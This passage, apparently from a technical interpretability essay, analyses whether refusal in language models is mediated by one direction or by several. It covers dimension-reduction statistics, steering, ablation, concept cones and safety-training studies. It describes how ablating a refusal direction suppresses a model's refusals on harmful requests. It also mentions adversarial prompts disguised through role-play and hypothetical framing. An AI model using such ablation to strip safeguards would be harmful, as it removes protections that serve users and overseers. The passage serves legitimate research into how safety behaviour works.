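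When a label has two values, the slices are the two classes, so by the argument for K classes the centred slice averages span at most one dimension. The difference between the averages is $\Sigma^{-1/2}r$ in standardized coordinates, and converting it back to the original coordinates gives $\Sigma^{-1}r$. With binary labels, the procedure therefore gives the mean difference corrected for covariance, which is also Fisher's direction.

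Li's test for the number of directions makes the limit visible in another way. To check whether there are more than K directions among p inputs, it compares a statistic with a chi-squared distribution that has

$$(p-K)(H-K-1)$$

degrees of freedom. With H = 2 and K = 1, this is zero. The data can show whether there is any direction at all, but there is nothing left with which to test for a second one.

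Statisticians already know this. *Probability-enhanced sufficient dimension reduction for binary classification* (2014) says that sliced inverse regression finds at most one direction for binary labels "since only two slices are available". Shin and colleagues repeat the point in 2017 and cite Cook and Lee's *Dimension Reduction in Binary Response Regression* (1999), which compared several methods for two-valued outcomes. This work has had little influence on papers that report "the" direction for a concept, even though the calculation is nearly the same.

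### Comparing covariances as well as averages

Li already noted that slice averages miss symmetric relationships and suggested looking at second moments, meaning variances and covariances. Cook and Lee introduced a method for binary labels that they call the difference of covariances. In the two-subtype example the noise contributes equally to both classes and cancels, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A) - \mathrm{Cov}(B) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0\\ -1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

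This matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, 2, with eigenvector $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. That is the direction missing from the averages, and together with r it spans the central subspace.

Sliced average variance estimation, or SAVE, gets both directions from one matrix. It standardizes the inputs, computes the covariance matrix $V_k$ of each class, and takes the top eigenvectors of

$$M = \sum_k p_k\,(I - V_k)^2,$$

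where $p_k$ is the share of inputs in class k. After standardization, the overall variance is 1 in every direction. Along a direction that is irrelevant to the label, the variance within each class is also 1, so it contributes nothing to M. If the class averages differ along some direction, part of the overall variance lies between the classes, so the variance within them falls below 1 on average. With noise of variance 1 in the example, M has eigenvalue 0.11 along r, 0.25 along (1, −1, 0) and 0 along the third axis. SAVE therefore finds the whole plane and ranks the missing direction above r.

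The table compares the layouts described earlier.

| Layout | Mean difference | Eigenvalues of Cov(A) − Cov(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Two subtypes | (1, 1, 0) | 2 along (1, −1, 0) |
| Variance 9 against 1 | zero | 8 along the wide axis |
| XOR | zero | 2 along (1, 1) and −2 along (1, −1) |
| Alternating points on a circle | zero | all zero |

The last row shows that second moments aren't always enough. The two triangles have identical averages and covariances, so SAVE returns nothing either. Ghojogh and colleagues call SAVE "exhaustive", meaning it recovers the entire central subspace, but it can do so only if every relevant direction affects an average or a covariance. Telling the triangles apart requires third moments or a flexible classifier.

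SAVE also assumes more than sliced inverse regression does. In *Asymptotics for Sliced Average Variance Estimation*, Li and Zhu (2007) list the linearity condition and a second condition that the covariance of the inputs, given their relevant part, is constant. Normally distributed inputs satisfy both, but it is unclear how closely language model activations do. If the second condition fails, the variance along a direction could differ between the two classes just because it depends on a relevant feature. Li and Zhu prove that for labels with finitely many values, the error of SAVE shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

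That rate leaves out a large dependence on dimension. An average in GPT-2-XL has 1,600 numbers, whereas a covariance matrix has 1,280,800 distinct entries. With 300 prompts per class, the 600 activations span at most 600 of the 1,600 dimensions, so the researcher can't standardize them without first reducing the dimension or adding a correction. SAVE can be inaccurate in small problems too. When Shin and colleagues simulated 200 observations with three inputs, two of which mattered, SAVE's estimated plane was tilted about 30 degrees from the true one.

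Their own method for binary labels came within about 4 degrees. It relies on a label having the same central subspace as the probability of that label given the input. This probability is continuous, so they can cut it at many levels even though the label has only two values. They train several linear support vector machines (classifiers that seek a wide margin between the classes), each with a different relative penalty for mistakes on the two classes. Each classifier approximates the boundary at a different probability, and its weight vector gives one direction. A principal component analysis of these vectors then estimates the subspace.

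Varying the penalties doesn't help if the classes are symmetric. The balanced two-subtype example stays the same when we swap x₁ and x₂. Each classifier minimizes a convex objective with a single best weight vector, so the swap must leave that vector unchanged too. Every classifier's vector therefore points along (1, 1, 0), whatever the penalties. In Shin and colleagues' simulation, one of the relevant inputs mattered only through its absolute value, which is also a symmetry (under a change of sign), so their success on that single dataset may owe something to chance. In the two-subtype example, covariances reveal the missing direction.

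## Why controlling a behaviour does not show that a concept is one-dimensional

The mean difference can miss much of what distinguishes two classes and still control a model's behaviour. Refusal is the best-known example.

### What the refusal experiment tested

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and computed a mean-difference vector for each layer and token position they considered. They used 32 more prompts per class to compare how strongly these vectors affected the model's behaviour, and kept one. Removing that vector across the model's layers suppressed refusal on 100 new harmful requests, and adding it induced refusal on 100 harmless ones. They describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal, and conclude that refusal is "mediated by a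 one-dimensional subspace".

Part of this result was guaranteed because each candidate was a single vector by construction. But the vector could easily have failed to change refusal, or worked only on the prompts that produced it or only at the layer it came from. Other mean differences do fail, such as the sycophancy vector of Panickssery and colleagues. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the difference in activations and how well steering worked.

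Successful steering may also be evidence that the individual differences behind the average point in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering works better when they do, and takes poor agreement as a sign that one vector approximates the behaviour badly. But success is only weak evidence about dimension, because an average can line up fairly well with vectors that span many dimensions, like the 11 in the simplified refusal example earlier.

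In their limitations section, Arditi and colleagues call their work an "existence proof" and acknowledge that what the directions mean remains unclear. An existence proof supports only Claim 1, that some direction works. It also isn't clear which concept would be one-dimensional, because a vector that switches refusal on might represent harmfulness, danger or a decision to decline.

### Two signals that each pass both tests

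Suppose a model has two signals, a and b, which might reflect how dangerous a topic is and how hostile the user's aim seems. Harmful prompts have activation (1, 1), harmless prompts have (0, 0), and the model refuses when

$$a + b > 1.5.$$

Removing a from a harmful prompt leaves (0, 1). The sum is 1, so the model stops refusing. Adding 2 units of a to a harmless prompt gives (2, 0), and the model starts refusing. So a passes both tests, and by symmetry so does b, even though it is perpendicular to a. One researcher could report a as the refusal direction and another could report b, and each would be right that their direction controls refusal.

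Many other directions also pass both tests. Removing the component along a unit vector at an angle φ to the diagonal (1, 1) leaves a harmful prompt with a sum of 2 sin²φ, which is below 1.5 if φ is less than 60 degrees. Adding 2 units of the same vector gives a harmless prompt a sum of 2√2 cos φ, which is above 1.5 if φ is less than about 58 degrees. Every direction within about 58 degrees of the diagonal therefore passes, and these make up almost two-thirds of all the lines in the plane.

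These formulas stay the same if we add dimensions that the readout ignores. With one extra dimension, we can choose three mutually perpendicular directions that are each 54.7 degrees from the diagonal, and all three pass. A researcher who counted perpendicular directions would get three, even though the readout depends on one number.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the diagonal, so it would fail to control the behaviour. Comparing a refusal direction with random vectors is a useful check that the direction is related to refusal, but it can't show that the direction is the only one.

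### What necessity and sufficiency tests leave open

Removal tests whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour, and addition tests whether it is sufficient. Several directions can each be necessary or sufficient, so passing both tests doesn't make a direction unique. The tests also don't show how many dimensions the readout has. To show this, we keep the same activations and change only the rule for refusing. The table shows what happens when we remove a from a harmful prompt or add 2 units of it to a harmless one, and when we do the same with the mean difference r = (1, 1), adding it once.

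| The model refuses when | Remove a | Add a | Remove r | Add r | Directions the readout uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b > 1.5 | stops | starts | stops | starts | 1 |
| a > 0.5 or b > 0.5 | continues | starts | stops | starts | 2 |
| a > 0.5 and b > 0.5 | stops | doesn't start | stops | starts | 2 |

(The results for b are the same as those for a.)

The mean difference r passes both tests under every readout rule, almost by construction. Adding r to the harmless average gives exactly the harmful average, and removing r sends both averages to the same point, here the harmless average. If prompts lie close to their class averages and the model refuses at one average but not the other, adding r has to induce refusal, whatever the readout. Removing r has to produce the same behaviour at both averages, although in general that could be refusal. Real prompts vary a lot within each class,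 so success is less automatic, but it still rules out few readouts.

Testing a by itself does distinguish the three rules, but the researcher would first need to know about a, which r doesn't provide. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same pattern for circuits in which two components, A and B, feed a third. If the third component needs both inputs, disrupting either one changes the output, but restoring only one in a disrupted run doesn't recover it. If either input is enough, restoring one recovers the output, and disrupting only one leaves it unchanged.

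Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, draw the narrower conclusion that such tests support. They investigate which parts of a model assemble a refusal direction, and base their analysis on sufficiency "rather than minimality". They also say they make no claim about the full refusal subspace.

### The case for treating refusal as one number

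Someone could accept all of this and still defend the single-direction reading. Under the first rule, the model uses only the sum a + b. Prompts at (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) have different activations but the same sum, so the model treats them alike. The sum predicts refusal for every input, and anyone who controls the sum controls refusal, so the difference a − b is irrelevant to monitoring or steering it. On this view, directions such as a, b and the diagonal are just different ways to turn the "one-dimensional control knob" of Joad and colleagues. A step of length 1 raises the sum by 1 along a or b, and by 1.41 along the diagonal.

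The architecture of language models gives this defence some support. Just before the output, a model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its rescaled final state with a vector for that token. The difference between two tokens' scores is therefore the dot product of that state with one fixed vector. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) computes the readout gradient at this point, the direction in which a small change to the state changes the answer fastest. When a task has only two answers, the gradients for all its inputs share almost exactly one direction. If refusal depends on a choice between two opening tokens, one direction could largely control it just before the output.

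Any choice between two tokens would have nearly one readout direction just before the output. This includes a model's choice between "Monday" and "Thursday", even though the model represents the days of the week in a circle. A concept can therefore occupy several dimensions and still have a one-dimensional readout.

Whether the readout at earlier layers depends on one number is an empirical question. A harmful prompt at (2, 0) would help answer it. Removing the diagonal component leaves (1, −1). If the model uses the sum, which is now 0, refusal stops. If either signal is enough, refusal continues because a is still 1. Testing different kinds of harmful request is therefore more informative than testing more of the same kind. To the extent that the 100 test requests of Arditi and colleagues covered different mixtures of signals, their result favours the sum over the "either" rule.

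The defence also applies only to the behaviour in question. Whether a model refuses might depend on a + b, while the reason it gives depends on a − b. A researcher could then ignore a − b when predicting refusals, but not when describing how the model represents harmful requests.

### "Mediated by" and "represented as"

This is the difference between "mediated by" and "represented as". In causal mediation analysis, a variable mediates an effect if the input influences the output through it. A model represents a concept along a direction if its activations along that direction carry information about the concept, whether or not the behaviour depends on that information. Under the first rule, a − b can carry information about the type of harm without mediating refusal.

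Several variables can also mediate the same effect, one after another. Tanyel and Ayvaz run a model on two inputs and copy internal states from one run into the other. In a standard transformer, if the inputs have the same length, copying the states at every position of a layer changes the output exactly as much as replacing the whole input, because all later computation depends only on those states. Every layer therefore mediates the whole effect, and we can't infer from this how many dimensions the concept takes up in any layer.

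Copying also shows a weakness in the earlier test of a. Replacing a harmless prompt with a harmful one raises a + b from 0 to 2. Copying only a or only b raises the sum by 1, and copying the component along the diagonal raises it by 2. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state, exactly for a linear readout like this one and approximately for others. So a mediates half of the effect, and copying only a doesn't induce refusal, because it brings the sum to 1, which is below the threshold.

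Steering with *a* worked only because we added 2 units, twice as much as any harmful prompt contains. No prompt in either class produces the resulting activation, (2, 0). A direction can therefore be "sufficient" at a strength that never occurs when the model runs normally.

### Pathways the model does not normally use

An intervention can also work by activating something that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this happens in activation patching, where researchers copy the component along one direction from one run into another. The problem arises when that direction combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one. Activations along the disconnected direction differ between the inputs, but nothing later in the model uses them. Activations along the dormant direction hardly differ between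 the inputs, but would change the output if moved.

Their example is a small network that copies its input x to its output:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries the signal. Suppose one run has input 1 and another has input 5. Copying the component along (1, 1, 0) from the second run into the first changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. A researcher would expect the same output from copying the signal, but the patch leaves h₃ at 1. The difference in h₁ between the two runs has instead changed h₂, which is otherwise always zero.

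Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John handed some milk to", the model predicts the right name, Mary, using the order of the names. They trained a direction in one MLP layer (a part of the model that processes each token separately) so that patching it would act like swapping that order. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching all of the layer's hidden activations slightly increased it, by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

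A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the wrong name now scored higher on average, and after a similar removal the reduction was 127.5%. Patching the full residual stream at that token reduced the preference by 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because every update at a token position passes through it.

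In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues dispute the term "illusion" and call these effects facts about the geometry of representations. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to a prediction, so one that shifts the model's preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

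Wu and colleagues also apply the removal check to h₃ in the small network. They split (0, 0, 1) into a part that doesn't affect the output and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine fails the check. But it fails only because the remainder is shorter than length 1. Patching along a line requires a vector of length 1, and when the remainder is rescaled to that length, the output changes to 5. However, (1, 1, 0) also passes the rescaled check, so the check doesn't support Makelov and colleagues' distinction between the two directions in this network either. The output is a single number, so both directions leave a remainder along the same line, (0, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden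 coordinates would exchange the roles of the directions. Their case is stronger in GPT-2, where the MLP layer and the residual stream are separate parts of the model.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of the problem to training. If researchers train a direction to have the largest possible effect, it can change the output more than copying the whole state does. With one such objective, a direction found in the final state of a small Qwen model changed the answer to a movie-review prompt three times as much as replacing the entire input. Part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output back. For example, if the score is a + b − c, raising all three values by 1 raises the score by 1, but copying only the changes to a and b raises it by 2. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess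 disappeared.

The mean difference is less exposed to these problems because its formula doesn't use the effect of the intervention. It also has no component along a direction whose average is the same in both classes, so at the layer where researchers compute it, it can't include a dormant direction like the one in the small network. There, the difference between inputs 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4), with zero in the second coordinate. The problems can still arise, though. Arditi and colleagues chose among their candidate vectors by effect, which favours large effects, and they applied the chosen vector at layers where it was no longer the difference between the class averages.

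### Whether a steering vector is unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ask whether we could recover a steering vector from its effects on the output. They argue that we can't. For a small intervention v, the change in the output is approximately Jv, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) contains the sensitivity of each output to each coordinate of the activation. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

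$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

so v and v + v₀ have the same approximate effect. Any multiple of v₀ works too, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The algebra is correct, but such a v₀ may not exist in a real model. J depends on the prompt, so a single v₀ would have to satisfy the equation for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath show that activations vary mostly within a small number of dimensions, about 60 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they say they have not verified that the output ignores the other dimensions. Makelov and colleagues looked for a subspace of GPT-2 Small's residual stream after layer 8 that all later components ignore, and found none.

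The experiments tested five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in this Llama model and a smaller Qwen model. For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a mean difference from 50 pairs of prompts and then added random perpendicular vectors to it. On average, this changed classifiers' scores for the trait by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which they count as negligible. But the perpendicular vectors had length 1, so if the mean difference was much longer, adding them barely changed its direction. In another test, on prompts like those that produced the vectors, score differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

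They also compared each mean difference with the first principal component of the activations. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. They interpret this to mean that two quite different vectors had equivalent effects. Alternatively, neither vector may have moved the score much in some cases, which seems especially plausible where the cosine similarity is negative.

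The model's raw outputs changed much more than the trait scores did. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the scores of the possible next tokens by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, steering moved them by 113.1 and the perpendicular vector by another 118.2. So the vectors aren't interchangeable in everything they do to the model, but different vectors can still have similar effects on the trait a researcher measures.

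That is enough to support Venkatesh and Kurapath's main conclusion, "The limitation is representational, not functional." Steering can work without revealing which direction represents the trait. But it does not follow that the trait has many dimensions. Under the rule a + b > 1.5, for example, adding (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) raises the sum by the same amount, although the readout uses only one direction. So finding several vectors that control refusal, or even a whole concept cone of them, does not show that refusal has several dimensions.

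## What methods that can return several directions find for refusal

A study can find more than one direction for refusal if it uses more than two classes, or if it searches for directions without subtracting averages. Researchers have tried both, mostly on open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They have found many directions that control refusal, but it is much harder to show that these directions are separate mechanisms.

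### Eleven categories of refusal

Joad and colleagues divided the prompts a model might decline into 11 categories. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Two cover requests the model can't fulfil, two cover incomplete or unanswerable requests, and the last covers harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each category, they computed a mean-difference vector from 32 of its prompts and 32 benign ones, so the 11 vectors could span up to 11 dimensions.

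In Gemma 2 9B, most of the cosine similarities between these vectors are moderate, but they vary widely. The cosine is 0.92 between the vectors for hate speech and crime, and −0.06 between those for incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The vectors for the safety categories are similar to one another, and those for incomplete, unanswerable and unsupported requests form a second group.

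Sampling noise is too small to explain these differences. When Joad and colleagues drew repeated samples from the same source of prompts, the resulting vectors had average cosines of 0.956 to 0.990. The lowest figure came from a dataset that mixes five of the categories, as we would expect if the mix varied slightly between samples. These figures are somewhat too high because some samples overlapped. For example, the hate speech source has only 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14. But when the researchers drew small, non-overlapping samples from a pool of about 20,000 prompts, the resulting vectors still had an average cosine of 0.96 with the vector from the whole pool.

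Ten of the 11 categories also share one pool of benign prompts, which probably makes their vectors look more alike than they are. If the benign prompts differ from the prompts in all ten categories in some general way, such as tone, that difference becomes part of all ten vectors.

Another possibility is that the vectors reflect the topics of the prompts instead of the kinds of refusal. Joad and colleagues found that every category covers many topics. They also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite another kind of refusal, then steered Gemma with the new vectors. In one case, the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had small effects in the intended direction (from 26 to between 30 and 33), and two had none. This is weak evidence that the vectors track the kind of refusal.

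### Different vectors, similar trade-offs

Despite these differences in direction, steering along the vectors had similar effects. Joad and colleagues tested 200 prompts, half of which the model should decline and half of which it should answer. They chose the prompts so that, without steering, the model refused half of each group. With strong steering, each of the 11 vectors made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each group. The results were similar in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, except that the vector for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

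Part of this similarity is a ceiling effect, since all vectors look alike once the model refuses nearly everything. At a moderate strength, the share of benign prompts that Gemma refused ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the vector. But the vectors seem to differ mainly in how much of each is needed. Six of them, from both groups, brought refusals of benign prompts to between 65% and 71% at one of the strengths tested, and at those strengths Gemma refused 95% to 100% of the prompts that it should decline. (Even the weakest steering brought that second rate to 89% or more, so there was little room for the vectors to differ.)

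The vectors do change the reasons the model gives for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the vector for requests that treat it as a person, all 25 responses they classified cited its limitations as an AI, whereas all 25 cited safety when they used a vector from general safety prompts. The contrast was weaker in Llama, where the first vector produced safety refusals more often than any other kind. Gemma behaves somewhat like the earlier example in which a + b determines whether the model refuses and a − b determines the reason.

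### One vector for several categories

Joad and colleagues also ablated each vector and measured how many of the model's refusals this stopped on prompts from all 11 categories. They compared the single-category vectors with a vector computed from a mixture of categories.

| Model | Highest for a single category | Mixed vector, main results | Plain mixture, average of five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
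| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 81.1% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.1% | 69.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 73.5% | 87.1% | 35.0% |

Of the three models, only Gemma shows a clear advantage from a plain mixture. In Qwen, the best single category did far better than the plain mixture, and its figure is even higher in the appendix, at 91.8%. The main results suggest that mixing helps in all three models, but in the appendix the same figures belong to other vectors. For Gemma and Llama, they match the best of five samples from a mixture with additional filtering, and for Qwen they match a vector from a single safety dataset.

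Even so, each of these vectors is one mean difference, including the one with an effect on 81% of Gemma's refusals. Distinct directions for different categories can therefore coexist with broad control by a single vector. A simple example shows how. Let the benign average be zero, and let category i have the average

$$a_i = c + s_i,$$

where c is common to all the categories and $s_i$ is specific to one. Suppose c and all the $s_i$ are perpendicular and equally long. This gives the simplified case from earlier, in which every pair of category vectors has a cosine of 0.5. If we ablate the vector of category 1 from the average activation of category 2, the result is

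$$\tfrac{1}{2}c + s_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}s_1,$$

which still contains half of the common part. The vector for an equal mixture is $c + \bar s$, where $\bar s$ is the average of the specific parts. Ablating it leaves $s_2 - \bar s$, with no common part at all. If the model refuses whenever more than a quarter of c is present, ablating the mixed vector stops every kind of refusal, while ablating a category's own vector stops only that kind.

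Gemma doesn't fit this example completely. Each category makes up about 9% of the test prompts on average, so a vector that controlled only its own category should stop roughly 9% of refusals. But ten of the 11 vectors stopped 4% or less. A vector from a selected set of prompts in one safety dataset stopped 75.8%, while the category vector from the same dataset stopped 1.8%. The choice of prompts within a category therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of categories.

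In Gemma, adding any of the 11 vectors induces refusal, but removing one rarely stops it. We would see this pattern if any one of several signals were enough for refusal, but also if the model refused whenever the sum of two signals, a + b, exceeded a low threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and a harmful prompt has a = b = 1, removing a leaves a sum of 1, so the model still refuses.

### A shared core and specific features

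Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out what the category vectors have in common. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large collection. Each direction belongs to a feature (they call these "latents"), which is either active or inactive for a given activation. The autoencoders for Gemma have 16,384 features per layer, far more than the number of dimensions in an activation, so their directions can't all be linearly independent.

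For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on benign prompts that the model answered. They kept the top 1,000 and compared the 11 lists. Most features on each list also appear on the others, and they interpret these as a shared core of refusal. Others appear on only one or a few lists, such as some that are active mainly on requests for exact predictions and others that are active mainly on requests to transcribe audio.

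The size of the core is uncertain. Joad and colleagues count between 878 and 893 features on all 11 lists, depending on the layer. But some pairs of lists in their own comparison share only 731 to 787 features, and the features common to all 11 lists can't outnumber those shared by any one pair, so the core must be smaller than they state. The ranking itself could also produce some of the overlap. Most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on most prompts, so a list of 1,000 may include many that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones.

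Stronger evidence is that a small number of features has the same effect on behaviour as the mean-difference vectors. When Gemma was steered with the average direction of the ten highest-ranked features for a category, refusals of both harmful and benign prompts rose with the strength of steering. Randomly chosen features had much weaker and less regular effects. This supports the idea that different category vectors are different mixtures of partly shared features. It doesn't show how many dimensions the shared part has, because averaging ten feature directions again produces a single vector.

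### Directions found by optimisation

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for vectors with the right effects by repeatedly adjusting a random vector, rather than by taking averages. Adding the vector had to induce refusal, and ablating it had to stop refusal while leaving answers to harmless prompts nearly unchanged.

The resulting vectors controlled refusal about as well as the mean difference or better, with fewer side effects. For example, ablating the mean difference lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8. Ablating the optimised vector lowered it only to 56.7. The mean difference therefore seems to include something that matters for truthful answers but isn't needed to control refusal. This is unsurprising, because it contains every average difference between two sets of prompts.

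They then searched for concept cones, in which every direction should control refusal. A cone consists of all non-negative combinations of some perpendicular basis vectors, excluding zero. The combinations must be non-negative because subtracting one basis vector from another could cancel their effects. To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated each separately.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. But as the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions in the cones became much less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell considerably beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones. They suggest this may be because the larger models' activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the largest model and 1,536 in the smallest). That explanation seems incomplete,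 since 1,536 dimensions already leave room for far more than five perpendicular vectors.

### A readout of one number also has a cone

Finding a cone of refusal directions is not enough to show that refusal has several dimensions, because a cone can also appear when the model's decision depends on only one number. In the earlier example, harmful prompts are at (1, 1) and the model refuses when a + b exceeds 1.5. Every direction within about 58 degrees of the diagonal passed both the steering test and the ablation test. The two axes are only 45 degrees from the diagonal, so they and every direction between them pass. This makes a and b the basis vectors of a two-dimensional cone, even though the model's decision depends only on the sum a + b.

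The same readout also explains why larger cones have weaker directions. Suppose the activation space has extra dimensions that the readout ignores. We can then choose n perpendicular basis vectors that all make the same angle with the diagonal. Ablating one of them from a harmful prompt leaves the sum

$$2\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

This equals 1 for a cone of two dimensions, 1.33 for three, 1.5 for four and 1.6 for five. The direction in the middle of the cone still brings the sum to zero, but the basis vectors become less effective, and at five dimensions ablating one no longer stops refusal. If the readout is one number, we would therefore expect the weakest directions to get worse as the cone grows, as Wollschläger and colleagues observed. A model with several mechanisms might show the same decline, so this result doesn't favour either explanation.

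They also found that different directions from a cone can work best for different prompts. Trying a few directions on each prompt and keeping the most effective one worked better than sampling several responses with a single direction. They interpret this as evidence that the directions capture complementary aspects of refusal. But the single-number readout can also produce this pattern. Suppose refusal depends only on the sum of a prompt's two coordinates, and consider harmful prompts at (2, 0) and (0, 2). Ablating a stops refusal of the first but not the second, and ablating b does the reverse.

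So a cone doesn't by itself show that refusal has several mechanisms.

### Independence under intervention

A better test is to intervene on one direction and check whether the other changes. Perpendicular directions can fail this test, because ablating one leaves the other unchanged only at the layer where we ablate it. For example, an early layer could write a signal along direction a, and a later layer could read it and write its result along a perpendicular direction b. Each direction might control refusal, but they would be two stages of one process.

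Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the mean difference. They then ablated each of the two directions in turn and measured how strongly the other appeared in the activations for 128 harmful prompts. In later layers, ablating either direction reduced the presence of the other, so the two were dependent there despite being perpendicular.

They therefore defined a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Write $x^{(l)}$ for the normal activation at layer l, and $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ for the activation at that layer when the direction v is ablated throughout the model. Two directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

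$$\cos(x^{(l)}, u) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-v}, u) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, v) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-u}, v).$$

In words, ablating either direction leaves the presence of the other unchanged. (Cosine similarity is an imperfect measure for this. In the two-signal example, removing a from (1, 1) leaves b at 1 but raises the cosine with b from 0.71 to 1, because the activation is now shorter. The problem should be small in real activations, where one direction usually contributes little to the total length.)

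With this condition added, the search still found several directions that controlled refusal. Each was approximately independent of the mean difference and of the directions found before it. Later directions were less effective, but all were still much more effective than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of these directions together had a larger effect than ablating one, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the mean difference. Ablating several mean-difference vectors from different layers brought no improvement.

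This is stronger evidence than a cone because it rules out the two-stage process just described. If the later signal depends on the earlier one, ablating the earlier signal changes the later one, and the pair fails the test. If a pair passes, the model is more likely to compute the two signals separately.

But separate signals can still feed into one decision. If the model computes signals a and b separately and adds them, ablating a wouldn't change b, so the two would be independent. Ablating both would also lower the sum more than ablating either one alone. So independence is evidence that several mechanisms contribute to refusal, but the readout that combines them may still be one-dimensional.

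Optimisation can also find pathways that the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues showed for activation patching. Wollschläger and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that changes to the input text, and not only direct intervention, can reduce how strongly one of the independent directions appears. They showed this for only one direction in one model.

They also acknowledge that optimising all their directions on the same target refusals and answers may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The search could not have shown, for instance, that one direction controls safety refusals and another controls refusals of unanswerable requests, as the category vectors of Joad and colleagues suggest.

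### What safety training changes

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared activations from before and after safety training instead of comparing two sets of prompts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse adversarial prompts that disguise harmful requests. For each layer, they then fitted a linear map that predicts the new activation from the old one,

$$x_{\text{after}} \approx Wx_{\text{before}} + b.$$

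If training had added the same vector to every activation, b would describe the whole change and W would be the identity matrix I. The matrix W − I therefore describes how the change depends on the prompt. A singular value decomposition splits W − I into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much each contributes. The method can return as many directions as the activation has dimensions, so finding only a few is informative, whereas finding one by subtracting two averages is not, because that subtraction always gives one direction.

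With ordinary fine-tuning on example responses, one direction accounted for most of the change in the first ten layers. The number of important directions then rose, peaked around layer 20, and fell back to one at the last layer. This pattern would fit a model that combines several signals into one decision. However, when Pan and colleagues trained the model on preferences between pairs of responses, the number kept rising through the last layer, so the return to a single direction depends on the kind of training.

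The largest direction predicted refusal well in later layers, and removing it eliminated the model's learned refusals. Smaller directions were related to features such as hypothetical framing and role-play. Removing one of these stopped the model from refusing one type of adversarial prompt, but not others. This selective effect is better evidence of separate functions than a cone, whose directions all have the same effect. However, the smaller directions influenced the largest one in later layers, so they may affect refusal mainly through the largest one.

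Pan and colleagues also compared their directions with the mean-difference vector. Among the 100 largest directions at each layer, the best one often predicted refusal almost as accurately as the mean difference, even though its cosine similarity with that vector was near zero. They infer that the mean difference combines several features. Choosing the best of 100 directions makes high accuracy easier to reach by chance, but the best direction taken from the trained model's activations alone did not predict refusal, so selection probably doesn't fully explain the result.

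The method can only find what training changed. If the model could recognise harmful content before training, as seems likely, the method may miss the directions for that ability. The number of directions it finds at a layer is therefore the dimension of the change training made to refusal, which may differ from the dimension of refusal itself.

### Gradients of a non-linear predictor

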